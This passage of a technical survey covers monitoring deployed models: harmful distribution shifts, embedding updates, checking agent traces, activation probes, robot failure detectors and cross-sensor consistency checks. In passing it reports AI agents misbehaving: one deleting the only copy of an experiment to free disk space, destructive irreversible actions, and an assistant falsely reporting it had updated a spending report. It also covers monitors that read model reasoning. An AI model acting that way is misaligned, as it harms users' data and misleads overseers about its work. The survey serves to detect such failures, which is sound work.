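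*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as the rise in a model's expected error above its normal level, much as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, so the size of a shift can be a poor predictor of its harm. Guan and Zhou studied a model that compares the embedding of a tissue image with the embeddings of two descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue. They used images from three hospitals as the baseline and tested the model on images from two other hospitals with different scanners. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random healthy one.

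| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by MMD, compared with normal variation | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlated features | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By the second measure, the harmless shift was twice as large as the harmful one. Confidence, which Guan and Zhou calculated as twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, moved in the same direction as quality. They tested 20 batches from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and staining methods, so the study has only two independent cases of the link between confidence and quality. The link would also fail if a model became confidently wrong.

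*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) finds a similar spread for TabPFN, a general-purpose model for data in tables. Shifts lowered its accuracy by 83.5 percentage points on one dataset, 8.9 on another and 1.5 on a third. On census data, accuracy rose by 9.5 points when the records changed from men's to women's. The study classes a loss as harmful if it exceeds 4.8 points, because chance could explain a smaller loss in a sample of 1,280. That limit depends on the sample size, and a loss below it, such as three points, could still be expensive for an insurer.

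*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that language models that accept images performed worse as shifts became stronger, whether the shifts affected the pictures, the text or both. The tests added blur or frost to the pictures and typing errors or synonyms to the text. But these experiments varied the strength of the same kind of change, while Guan and Zhou compared two different scanners. Monitoring in use is usually closer to the scanner comparison, since the kind of change isn't known in advance.

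One way to reduce needless alarms is to test for a shift larger than a tolerated amount. Potgieter and colleagues let the user choose that amount, such as 5 percentage points in any band, and replace the PSI with

PRS = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p₀ⱼ)² / p₀ⱼ

For the damage scores in the example above, the PRS is 0.034, so with 1,000 scores, n × PRS = 34. This is far above 9.5, the limit for testing whether anything has changed. But if the insurer tolerates a shift of 5 points in each band, the limit rises to about 80 and there is no alarm. Choosing the tolerance is difficult because a 5-point shift may be harmless in one band and expensive in another.

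Labelling a few items is more direct. Rabanser and colleagues took the images that a classifier had most confidently identified as new and checked whether the original model labelled them correctly. This required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. After an alarm on 5,000 forms, a clerk might check the 50 that look least like the old ones. If the text reader has read those correctly, the shift is probably harmless to it, though it could still affect a later component. If it has misread many, the clerk should also check a random sample, because the most unusual forms can make average accuracy look worse than it is.

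A negative result from a shift test is also weak evidence, since it can't rule out concept drift. Naveed and colleagues list the link between detected shifts and their effects as an open problem, along with drift in embeddings and multi-modal inputs.

### Harm to one group

A shift can seriously harm one group while every average stays within its limits. Suppose the insurer updates its image model, and the new version scores damage to vans, which make up 4% of claims, 15 points too low.

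| | Vans | Other vehicles | All claims | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage scores close to an assessor's, before | 90% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Damage scores close to an assessor's, after | 50% | 91% | 89.4% | 88% |
| Correct final decisions, before | 94% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Correct final decisions, after | 74% | 94% | 93.2% | 92% |

The check on the image model and the check on the final output both pass, although about one in four decisions on vans is now wrong. A shift test on all damage scores would be slow to detect the problem. If scores for other vehicles stay the same on average, the overall average falls by only 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 points, or 0.03 standard deviations, which takes about 8,700 claims to detect. Among vans alone, the shift is 0.75 standard deviations, which takes 14 vans to detect. About 350 ordinary claims will include that many vans, and none of the claims need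 to be labeled.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for groups with a large loss of performance, including groups that nobody thought to test separately. It then tests whether the loss comes from a change in the inputs or in their relation to the correct answers, and which features are involved. The method measures performance by the share of wrong predictions, so it needs the correct answers, unlike a shift test on damage scores.

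### When an embedding model changes

An update to an embedding model makes the old baseline useless, even if the new model is better. The individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, and a new version may arrange them differently. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the update rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The angles between embeddings stay the same, so a search system that recalculates the embeddings of all its documents and questions returns the same results as before. But a two-sample test against the old embeddings would raise an alarm, and a classifier that relied on the first number would fail.

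The same change is therefore harmless to one downstream component but breaks another. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines classifiers that detect toxic text from a language model's embeddings. Systems with such classifiers usually assume that a text's embedding stays nearly the same when the language model changes. The study simulates violations of this assumption by adding random noise to the embeddings, shifting them in a fixed direction, and rotating them. The 11-day failure also came from a change to embeddings, in this case to how an index normalised them.

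A versioned interface helps prevent such mismatches. Every output carries its format, its units and the version of the component that produced it. The monitor can then avoid comparing new embeddings with a baseline from a different version, and a downstream component can reject output from a version it wasn't built for. These checks depend on accurate version numbers, but a supplier may update a hosted model without announcing it.

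The insurer can detect an unannounced update by regularly running the same several hundred photos and forms through each component. It doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the inputs never change and any difference in output must come from the component or its settings. If a component always gives the same output for the same input, one changed score is enough to show that the component or its settings changed. Language models' outputs often vary between runs, so the insurer first has to measure how much they vary without an update.

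Reference items also let a team separate a model change from a data change when both happen at once. For example, the average damage score might rise from 40 to 47 in a week when the insurer updates the image model and a hailstorm passes through.

| Average damage score | Reference photos from the baseline period | Last week's photos |
|---|---|---|
| Old image model | 40 | 41 |
| New image model | 46 | 47 |

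Live scores rose by 7 points. The new model scores the same reference photos 6 points higher than the old one did, so the change in the live photos accounts for only 1 point. If the monitor had compared only live scores, staff might have blamed the hail for the whole increase.

The insurer can also run the old model on last week's photos as a check. Here the average rises by one point under both models. If the old model had given last week's photos an average of 47, the two versions would agree on those photos but differ on the reference photos. The effect of the update would then depend on the kind of photo, and the reference photos alone would have given a misleading estimate of it. The insurer should therefore keep the old version available for a while and add recent kinds of claims to the reference set.

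After an update, the insurer can build a new baseline immediately by running the stored inputs from the old baseline period through the new version. It should first check that the downstream components still work well with the new outputs. Using live data from the first week after the update would be easier, but any fault the update introduced would become part of the baseline.

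## Checking the intermediate steps of a single run

A shift test on last week's claims can show that something has changed, but not which letters contain a mistake. To find those letters, the insurer has to check individual runs, where a run is everything the pipeline does for one claim. A check during the run can stop a wrong payment before it goes out. A check soon afterwards can't, but it can use the whole record, including what happened after the suspicious step.

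The end of a run often doesn't show what went wrong earlier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a search engine or a command line. In 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct on its own. In another run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

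### What a trace contains

A trace records every call in a run, with its input and output. Many tools store traces in a standard format called OpenTelemetry, which divides a run into spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a search or a call to a language model, and records its start time, its input and output, and whether it reported an error.

Traces can be very long. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or repaired software. The research traces averaged about 290,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the software traces averaged more than 600,000. The full software traces were too long for three of the eight language models they tested.

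### Four checks on readable steps

Suppose the insurer lets its letter-writing model search the policy conditions and use a calculator, so that the letter can explain the payment. Each new step produces text or numbers that a program, a second model or a clerk can check.

Checks on retrieved documents test whether the search found the right version of the right customer's policy, including the passage the letter needs. A program can compare version numbers, but judging relevance usually takes a model or a person. A support check then splits the letter into single statements and looks for a passage in the documents that backs each one.

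For a tool call, the monitor can test whether the arguments have the right format and whether each value appears in an earlier step. The right format alone is weak evidence that a call is correct, because a calculator will accept a house number in place of a repair cost. Some calls also need a check before they run. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their traces, most of them destructive operations on files or databases. Three quarters were irreversible, and a search for suspicious keywords missed 77% of them.

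Checks on plan progress compare the steps taken with the steps planned, and look for skipped steps and calls that repeat without any new result. However, an agent that follows a bad plan will still pass these checks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 10,000 runs, which found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

### A convincing letter based on an old policy

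In this invented trace, a customer claims €1,200 for a repair. The excess is the part of the cost that customers pay themselves.

| Step | Input | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The claim | Look up the excess, subtract it, write the letter | Passed: the later steps follow the plan |
| Search | "Excess for collision damage" | Conditions from 2024, with an excess of €300 | Failed: the customer's policy is from 2026 |
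| Calculator | 1,200 − 300 | 900 | Passed: both numbers appear in earlier steps |
| Letter | The 2024 conditions and the result | A promise to pay €900 | Passed: the retrieved conditions support the sum |

The 2026 conditions set the excess at €500, so the customer should receive €700. The letter reads well, its arithmetic is correct and it cites a real document. The support check passes because it compares the letter with the version the search found, which is the wrong one. Only comparing the dates reveals the mistake.

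If the excess had been €300 in both years, the same faulty search would have led to the correct payment, and no check on the final output could have found the fault. The alarm would still be useful, because the same fault might lead to a wrong payment for the next customer. But a monitor that reports every wrong step will also report many that later steps repair. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, software agents still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, since a failing test often exposed it. Computer-use agents, which get less such feedback, solved 19%.

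*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, a system that makes such comparisons automatically after a run. Starting from a list of criteria for the task, a language model searches the trace and the final state (the files and records the agent left behind) and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate checker retrieves that source and rejects the claim if the source doesn't support it. In one example, an assistant told a user that it had updated a spending report as requested. The report gave the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved gave $1,832.48.

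Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one with an inserted fault. It detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Two other automatic judges with access to the full trace detected 74% and 84%, with false-alarm rates of 7% and 13%. These judges did particularly badly when an action silently failed to change the stored data, because they did not compare the trace with the final state.

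If one run in 100 contained such a fault, about a third of Sauron's alarms would be justified. That share could be lower in ordinary use, because all the runs came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks and the researchers chose the kinds of fault. In a separate test with an average of 26 criteria per run, checking cost about $3 a run. That may be acceptable for a €6,000 claim but not for every claim for a cracked mirror.

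### Finding the decisive error

After a failure, staff want to know which step caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run after a correction to what agent i did at step t, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. The error is decisive if

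Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the insurer's trace, the run would have succeeded if the calculation had been 1,200 − 500 or if the search had found the 2026 conditions. The search came first, so the search error counts.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error.

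Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to name the responsible agent, at 53.5%, while going step by step was best for naming the step where the error occurred, but was right only 14.2% of the time. Both figures average over tests in which the methods were given the correct final answer and tests in which they weren't. A monitor usually lacks that answer. Without it, the step-by-step method found the error in 15.3% of logs from automatically generated systems, which had at most ten steps, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On logs from a hand-built system, many of them much longer, it found the error in 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. In the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost nothing.

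All three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but across all runs they correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures. An insurer could use these failure counts to decide which component to examine first.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 traces to develop MAST, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups, which concern system design, cooperation between agents, and checking of the result. The team also released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. Human annotators agreed closely when applying MAST, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

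For TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues marked 841 errors in their 148 traces and asked language models to identify the span and type of each. About 42% of the errors were wrongly formatted output or ignored instructions, many of them minor. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 18% of the errors in the research traces and 5% in the software traces.

| Test | Early result, 2025 | Later result, 2026 |
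|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems: correct step | 25.5% | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-built system: correct step | 8.8% | 28% |
| TRAIL, research: correct span and type | 18% | 44% |
| TRAIL, software: correct span and type | 5% | 10% |

The later TRAIL results come from Sauron with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model recovered only 22% and 4% of the known errors when it read each trace in a single pass, as in the original test, so most of the gain seems to come from Sauron's search method. However, Sauron's runs on TRAIL cost about twice as much, and the measure doesn't account for false errors that a system reports.

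The later Who&When figures are the best published results that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) list in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Identifying the step that caused a failure is still harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this gap with every method it compared.

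Longer tasks remain difficult to check. Rahman and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best results were 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Scout, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled steps, did better and also worked on scientific tasks that were not in its training data. Having Scout choose among several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on one computer-use benchmark, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark.

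Finding the first mistake early matters because one mistake tends to be followed by another. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. But in about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single turning point. A monitor that must always identify one step will produce misleading results for these runs.

### High scores without reading the trace

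Some high scores for locating errors come from how people label the errors. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step as the error, without reading the trace. On three sets of customer-service runs, it was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by giving up, and by convention the label marks the point where they gave up.

The researchers replayed the runs and could confirm a decisive step, after which the goal was out of reach, in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On those 66, the rule did little better than guessing. They therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule of this kind. On Who&When, such rules reach only 16% and 12%, so the later results of 52% and 28% reflect some skill.

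The cause of a failure can also lie far from the end of the run. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long agent runs, the median distance from the root error to the last step was between 24 and 186 steps, depending on the source of the runs. Even an approximate location would save staff much reading. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) placed 72.8% of its predictions within five steps of the critical error, before or after it. A late prediction is of little use to an automatic system that has to step in before the damage spreads, and only 50.2% of the predictions fell on the critical step or up to three steps before it.

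Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs, including some with images and video. The researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. The inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The files can also reveal where the errors were inserted, so *BLADE* (2026) removed that information before testing its own method on these runs.

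### Distance from normal activations

A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers the network calculates internally while it processes an item. This requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of hosted models often don't give. The simplest method compares the activations in a new run with those from successful runs.

Let h be the list of activations at one step, μ the average list in successful runs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

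D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), because one activation is rarely high while the other is low.

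A model has thousands of activations, and estimating all their correlations takes many runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore used a simpler version that ignores correlations. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations from its mean, combined these into one distance per step, and scored each run by its most unusual step.

They applied this to 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. They used the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, to measure how well the scores separated failed runs from successful ones.

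| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance between activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance between texts | 0.551 |
| A language model as judge | 0.433 |

Part of the advantage came from run length, since failing agents often work for longer. After controlling for length, the AUC for activations fell to 0.679. It was 0.624 in a test limited to failures without any tool error, which other monitors are most likely to miss.

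A monitor with an AUC of 0.787 still raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor's threshold is set to flag 10% of good runs. It then flags 99 good runs and, at the accuracy Naagarajan and Streif measured, about 6 of the failed ones, so only 6% of the runs it flags have failed. If 50 of the 1,000 runs fail, the share is 25%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first.

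### Probes trained on successes and failures

A probe is a small model that predicts something from another model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Developers train the probe on activations from runs they have labelled as successes or failures, adjusting the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With weights of 2 and −1, b = −1 and activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probability of failure is 82%. A probe can learn to ignore harmless differences, such as whether a customer writes in German or French, if its training data include successes in both languages. The Mahalanobis distance is calculated without examples of failure, so it flags every unusual activation.

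Labels don't always help. In Naagarajan and Streif's study, a probe trained on labelled runs did worse than the distance, possibly because it had so few successes to learn from.

Probes can read out what a model represents as well as predict whether it will fail. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, describes a 2025 study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that translated activations into simple statements, such as "Greg is a nurse". Their probes first detect names, countries and occupations in the activations, then identify which ones belong together. The researchers trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In three tests designed to make the model answer wrongly, including one that exploited gender bias, the extracted statements matched the input more closely than the model's own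 answers did.

This result also shows a limit of checking readable text, since what a model writes can differ from what it represents internally. The problem is greatest for written reasoning. When the insurer's model sends 1,200 and 300 to the calculator, the calculator uses those numbers. But when the model writes that it referred a claim because of the damage score, the customer's postcode may have caused the referral. Staff can test this by changing the postcode and running the claim again. If the recommendation changes, the stated reason was incomplete.

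Reasoning text is still worth monitoring. Sisodia also summarises an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations. In nearly all settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

### Failure detection in robots

A robot's monitor has to give a warning during the run, before the robot drops or breaks something. *SAFE* (2025) tests a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models can succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones, so a detector most needs to work on new tasks.

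SAFE reads activations from the model's last layer. Its developers trained it on many tasks together, with a label only for whether the whole attempt succeeded, so nobody had to mark the moment of failure. In one version, a small network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum of these values so far. The score can only rise, even when all goes well, so a fixed limit would eventually flag many good attempts. SAFE therefore uses a limit that changes over time:

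1. Run the detector on successful attempts that were not part of its training.
2. Calculate the average score μₜ at each time t.
3. Choose a margin hₜ so that a share 1 − α of successful attempts stay below μₜ + hₜ from start to finish.
4. Raise an alarm when a new attempt crosses that limit.

This procedure is a form of conformal prediction. If α is 10%, at most 10% of new successful attempts should ever raise a false alarm, provided they resemble the attempts used to set the limit.

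SAFE's developers compared it with other methods in four simulated settings, keeping some tasks out of training. The table shows average AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, sum of values over time | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, network with a memory of earlier moments | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to the most similar known activations | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Variation between ten proposed movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
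| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 |

On familiar tasks, the distance methods were about as good as SAFE. SAFE did better on new tasks, although it was not the best method in every setting. It added less than a millisecond to each decision, whereas generating ten movements to compare them made the two robot models tested for speed about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

How early the warning comes depends on α. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but delays justified ones. In the simulated attempts, SAFE's alarms at some settings came, on average, before the moment that people had marked as the failure. But in the examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip, which is early enough to call a person but too late to prevent the failure.

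### New tasks and new models

The limit on false alarms is least certain on new tasks. SAFE sets this limit using familiar tasks, and it depends on new attempts resembling the old ones, which may not be true of an unfamiliar task. An attempt may then look unusual just because the robot is handling an object that is new to it.

The Mahalanobis distance had this weakness. In one simulated setting, its AUC fell from 88.4 on familiar tasks to 52.8 on new ones, little better than guessing. SAFE's simpler version fell only from 89.5 to 84.8, although each robot in that setting had only one new task at a time. An insurer could expect similar trouble when it starts to cover motorcycles. Its image model's activations would be far from the old average even for photos the model scores correctly, so a distance monitor would flag nearly every motorcycle claim until staff had collected successful ones.

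A model can also make an error while its activations are fairly normal. Naagarajan and Streif applied their distance to arithmetic problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, and its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across models.

Changing another part of the system can also disable a monitor. In one experiment, when a smaller open model replaced GPT-4o in the role of the customer, the AUC of the monitor that compared texts fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the monitored agent was the same. The monitor that used activations did not get worse, with an AUC of 0.781 before the change and 0.810 after. But its baseline, like a baseline of embeddings, becomes invalid when the model that produced it changes.

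Trained systems for locating errors have the same difficulty. *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step in 82.0% of failures from benchmarks it had not trained on. It found the step in 49.0% of failures from software frameworks it had not trained on, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step.

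## Checking whether different input types agree

A cross-modal consistency check compares two conclusions about the same item at the same time, so it can find an error in a single claim or camera image even if nothing like it has happened before. It doesn't need the correct answer, because two incompatible conclusions can't both be right. Shift tests and activation monitors instead compare new data with a baseline. An update or a new kind of case can make that baseline useless.

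In the claims pipeline, the insurer could run the check in five steps:

1. Bring both inputs into a common form. The damage score for a dented door is 10, and the insurer's table of typical bills converts this to about €400.
2. Match the items. The form lists a door, so the program compares its repair cost with the score for the door and leaves out a photo of a broken mirror.
3. Calculate the difference. The customer claims €6,000, which is €5,600 more than the typical bill.
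4. Allow for known noise. In past claims with a score of 10, 99% of repair bills were below €900. The program therefore accepts a claim for €700 but treats one for €6,000 as a conflict.
5. Log the result or raise an alarm. The program holds back the €6,000 payment until a person has looked at it. It also stores both values for every claim, including those that pass, so that staff can later calculate the disagreement rate.

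With this limit, about 1% of genuine claims will still count as conflicts. A lower limit would detect smaller errors but delay more genuine claims.

### LiDAR boxes on a camera image

A LiDAR model describes a car as a box in three dimensions, measured in metres, while a camera model draws a rectangle measured in pixels. To compare them, a program converts the eight corners of the LiDAR box to the camera's coordinates, using the known positions and angles of both sensors. If a corner is X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, its position in the image is

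u = u₀ + f · X/Z and v = v₀ + f · Y/Z

where (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The smallest rectangle around the eight projected corners can then be compared with the camera's rectangle.

Suppose f is 1,000 and the rear of a car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, is 20 metres ahead. The rear covers 90 by 75 pixels. If the camera model's rectangle has the same size but lies 20 pixels to the side, the two rectangles overlap by 5,250 pixels and together cover 8,250. Their intersection over union, the usual measure of overlap, is 5,250/8,250, or 0.64. Many programs match two rectangles if this value exceeds 0.5.

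The allowance for noise depends on distance. If a bump turns the camera by half a degree, objects near the centre of the image move by about 9 pixels. The car's rectangles still overlap, but a pedestrian half a metre wide and 60 metres away covers only about 8 pixels, so the pedestrian's rectangles no longer do. A sudden rise in conflicts over small, distant objects may therefore mean that the camera has moved and both models are working normally.

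In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) tested a check that compares camera and LiDAR detections on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. A model assertion is a short program that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number showing how serious a possible error is, or 0 if it finds none. Their simplest example returns the number of LiDAR boxes that overlap with no camera box. It would miss a car that only the camera model had detected, because it goes through only the LiDAR boxes.

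The camera-LiDAR check took 11 lines of code, or 28 with helper functions such as the one that calculates overlap. The researchers examined 50 of its alarms at random and found that a model had made a real error in 98% of them.

This figure measures precision but not recall, because nobody counted the errors that raised no alarm. The precision may also be high partly because the camera model was weak, with a mean average precision of only 10.6 out of 100 before retraining. When a model makes many mistakes, most conflicts are real errors. With a better model, a larger share of the alarms would come from other causes, such as a camera that has moved. Kang and colleagues also used the LiDAR boxes as training examples for the camera model, which raised its score to 14.1 without human labelling.

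A separate test on traffic video used checks that compare successive frames, for example to find a car that disappears for one frame and then returns. Some of the errors these checks found were among the model's most confident outputs, at about the 94th percentile. A monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would have missed them. Since these checks used one camera, the result doesn't show how many confident errors a camera-LiDAR check would find.

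A later paper, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022), describes Fixy, a system for finding vehicles and people that human labellers missed in LiDAR recordings. Fixy learns which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object, and uses them to rank the objects that a model detected but the labellers did not. In one 15-second scene that the researchers checked completely, 24 objects had no label, and Fixy's top-ranked candidates included 18 of them, a recall of 75%.

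On another dataset, a hand-written consistency check was right about 32% to 39% of its top ten candidates, compared with 69% for Fixy. Consistency checks can therefore have a precision of 98% in one task and less than 40% in another, so a team has to measure precision again whenever it changes the models or the kind of error it is looking for.

### Measurements and predicted values

Some sensors measure different quantities, so their readings cannot be compared directly. For example, a wheel sensor measures speed, while a satellite receiver measures position. A program can instead predict what each sensor should measure and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction.

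*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking sensor readings in a driverless racing car that reached 256 km/h. The car's software uses motion sensors to update its estimate of position, speed and direction many times a second. It then compares this estimate with readings from LiDAR, satellite positioning and the wheels, and divides each difference by the sensor's known noise. If the result exceeds a limit, the software gives that reading less weight.

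Suppose the software predicts that the car is 100 metres past the start line. The LiDAR reading is 100.4 metres and the satellite reading is 103 metres, each with a normal error of 0.5 metres. The scaled residuals are 0.8 and 6. With a limit of 2, the LiDAR reading keeps its full weight and the satellite reading gets a weight of 2/6, or one third.

At top speed the car covers 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct reading that arrives late would look badly wrong. The software therefore stores its recent estimates and compares each late reading with the estimate closest to the time of measurement. It discards the reading if no estimate is close enough in time. The normal size of a residual also depends on direction. On the track, position residuals were generally within 0.3 metres sideways but reached about 2 metres along the direction of travel, so a one-metre residual would be suspicious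 only if it were sideways.

Reducing the weight of bad readings keeps the car on course but hides the failing sensor. The team should log the weights and investigate any sensor whose weight keeps falling. Slow faults are harder to find this way because the estimate depends partly on earlier readings from the same sensors. A sensor that drifts by a centimetre a second can pull the estimate with it and keep the residual small.

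When two sensors estimate the same quantity, a program can compare them directly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest this measure for the distance to an object:

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar + ε)

Here d is each sensor's distance estimate, σ is its uncertainty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera estimate is 42 metres with an uncertainty of 4, and the radar estimate is 30 metres with an uncertainty of 1, e is 12/5, or 2.4.

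Zhou and colleagues proposed this check but did not test it. Their experiments measured how well five systems that combine camera and radar data perform on bad input. They distorted the camera image in eight ways and corrupted the radar data in three, affecting one sensor at a time. The mildest vertical motion blur lowered the detection scores of the two object detectors by 20% and 14%, and raised the average error of one distance-estimation system to three and a half times its normal value. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the two detection scores by only about 3%.

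Because the detectors rely mainly on the camera, a radar fault can go unnoticed until the camera also fails, for example in low sun. A consistency check could reveal the fault earlier. But most of the systems in the study combine camera and radar data before they produce a result, so a team would first have to add a separate estimate from each sensor.

Even a reliable alarm wouldn't identify the faulty sensor. In the example, e is 2.4 whether the true distance is 30 metres and the camera is wrong, or 42 metres and the radar is wrong. Finding the faulty one requires more evidence, such as a third sensor's reading or the object's position a moment earlier.

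### Conflict between uncertain sources

A sensor that has no information about a place doesn't contradict one that has. Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence, makes this distinction explicit. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers and may assign part of it to "don't know". The conflict k between two sources is the sum of the products of their beliefs in incompatible answers:

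k = Σ m₁(A) · m₂(B), for all A and B that cannot both be true

Suppose a robot stands in front of a glass wall. Its laser passes through the glass, so the laser assigns 0.8 to "empty" and 0.2 to "don't know". Its sonar gets an echo and assigns 0.7 to "occupied" and 0.3 to "don't know". The only incompatible pair is "empty" and "occupied", so k = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the echo were faint and the sonar assigned only 0.2 to "occupied" and 0.8 to "don't know", k would fall to 0.16.

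Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency*, studied a standard measure based on k, the weight of conflict:

Con = log(1/(1 − k))

With natural logarithms, Con is 0.82 for the clear echo and 0.17 for the faint one. It is zero when there is no conflict and grows without limit as k approaches 1. The values can be added, so many small conflicts about the same place can produce a large total.

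Carlson and Murphy drove a robot with sonar and laser through three hallways, five times each. They built separate sonar and laser maps for each run, which gave 30 experiments, and divided each map into squares of about 10 centimetres. Because each map used only one sensor, the study measured conflicts between successive readings from that sensor and did not test sonar against laser.

The best of the 11 indicators flagged none of the accurate maps and missed 7% of the inaccurate ones. It uses Philippe Smets's variant of the theory, in which conflict accumulates belief of its own. It counts how often a single reading raises the conflict by at least 10% in a square that already had at least 50% belief in "occupied" or "empty". The simple total of Con did badly, with a correlation with map error of about −0.47, which means that maps with more conflict tended to be more accurate.

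The error rates are probably optimistic, because Carlson and Murphy used the same 30 experiments to choose the best indicator from 355 combinations of indicators and thresholds. They also warn that the method is weak when the sources fail under the same conditions. Lasers can't detect clean glass, and sonar often misses smooth walls because the sound bounces away from the sensor. Both sensors worked poorly in the hallway with large windows. If both missed a pane of glass, their readings would match and wrongly show a clear path.

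### Conflicts without a fault

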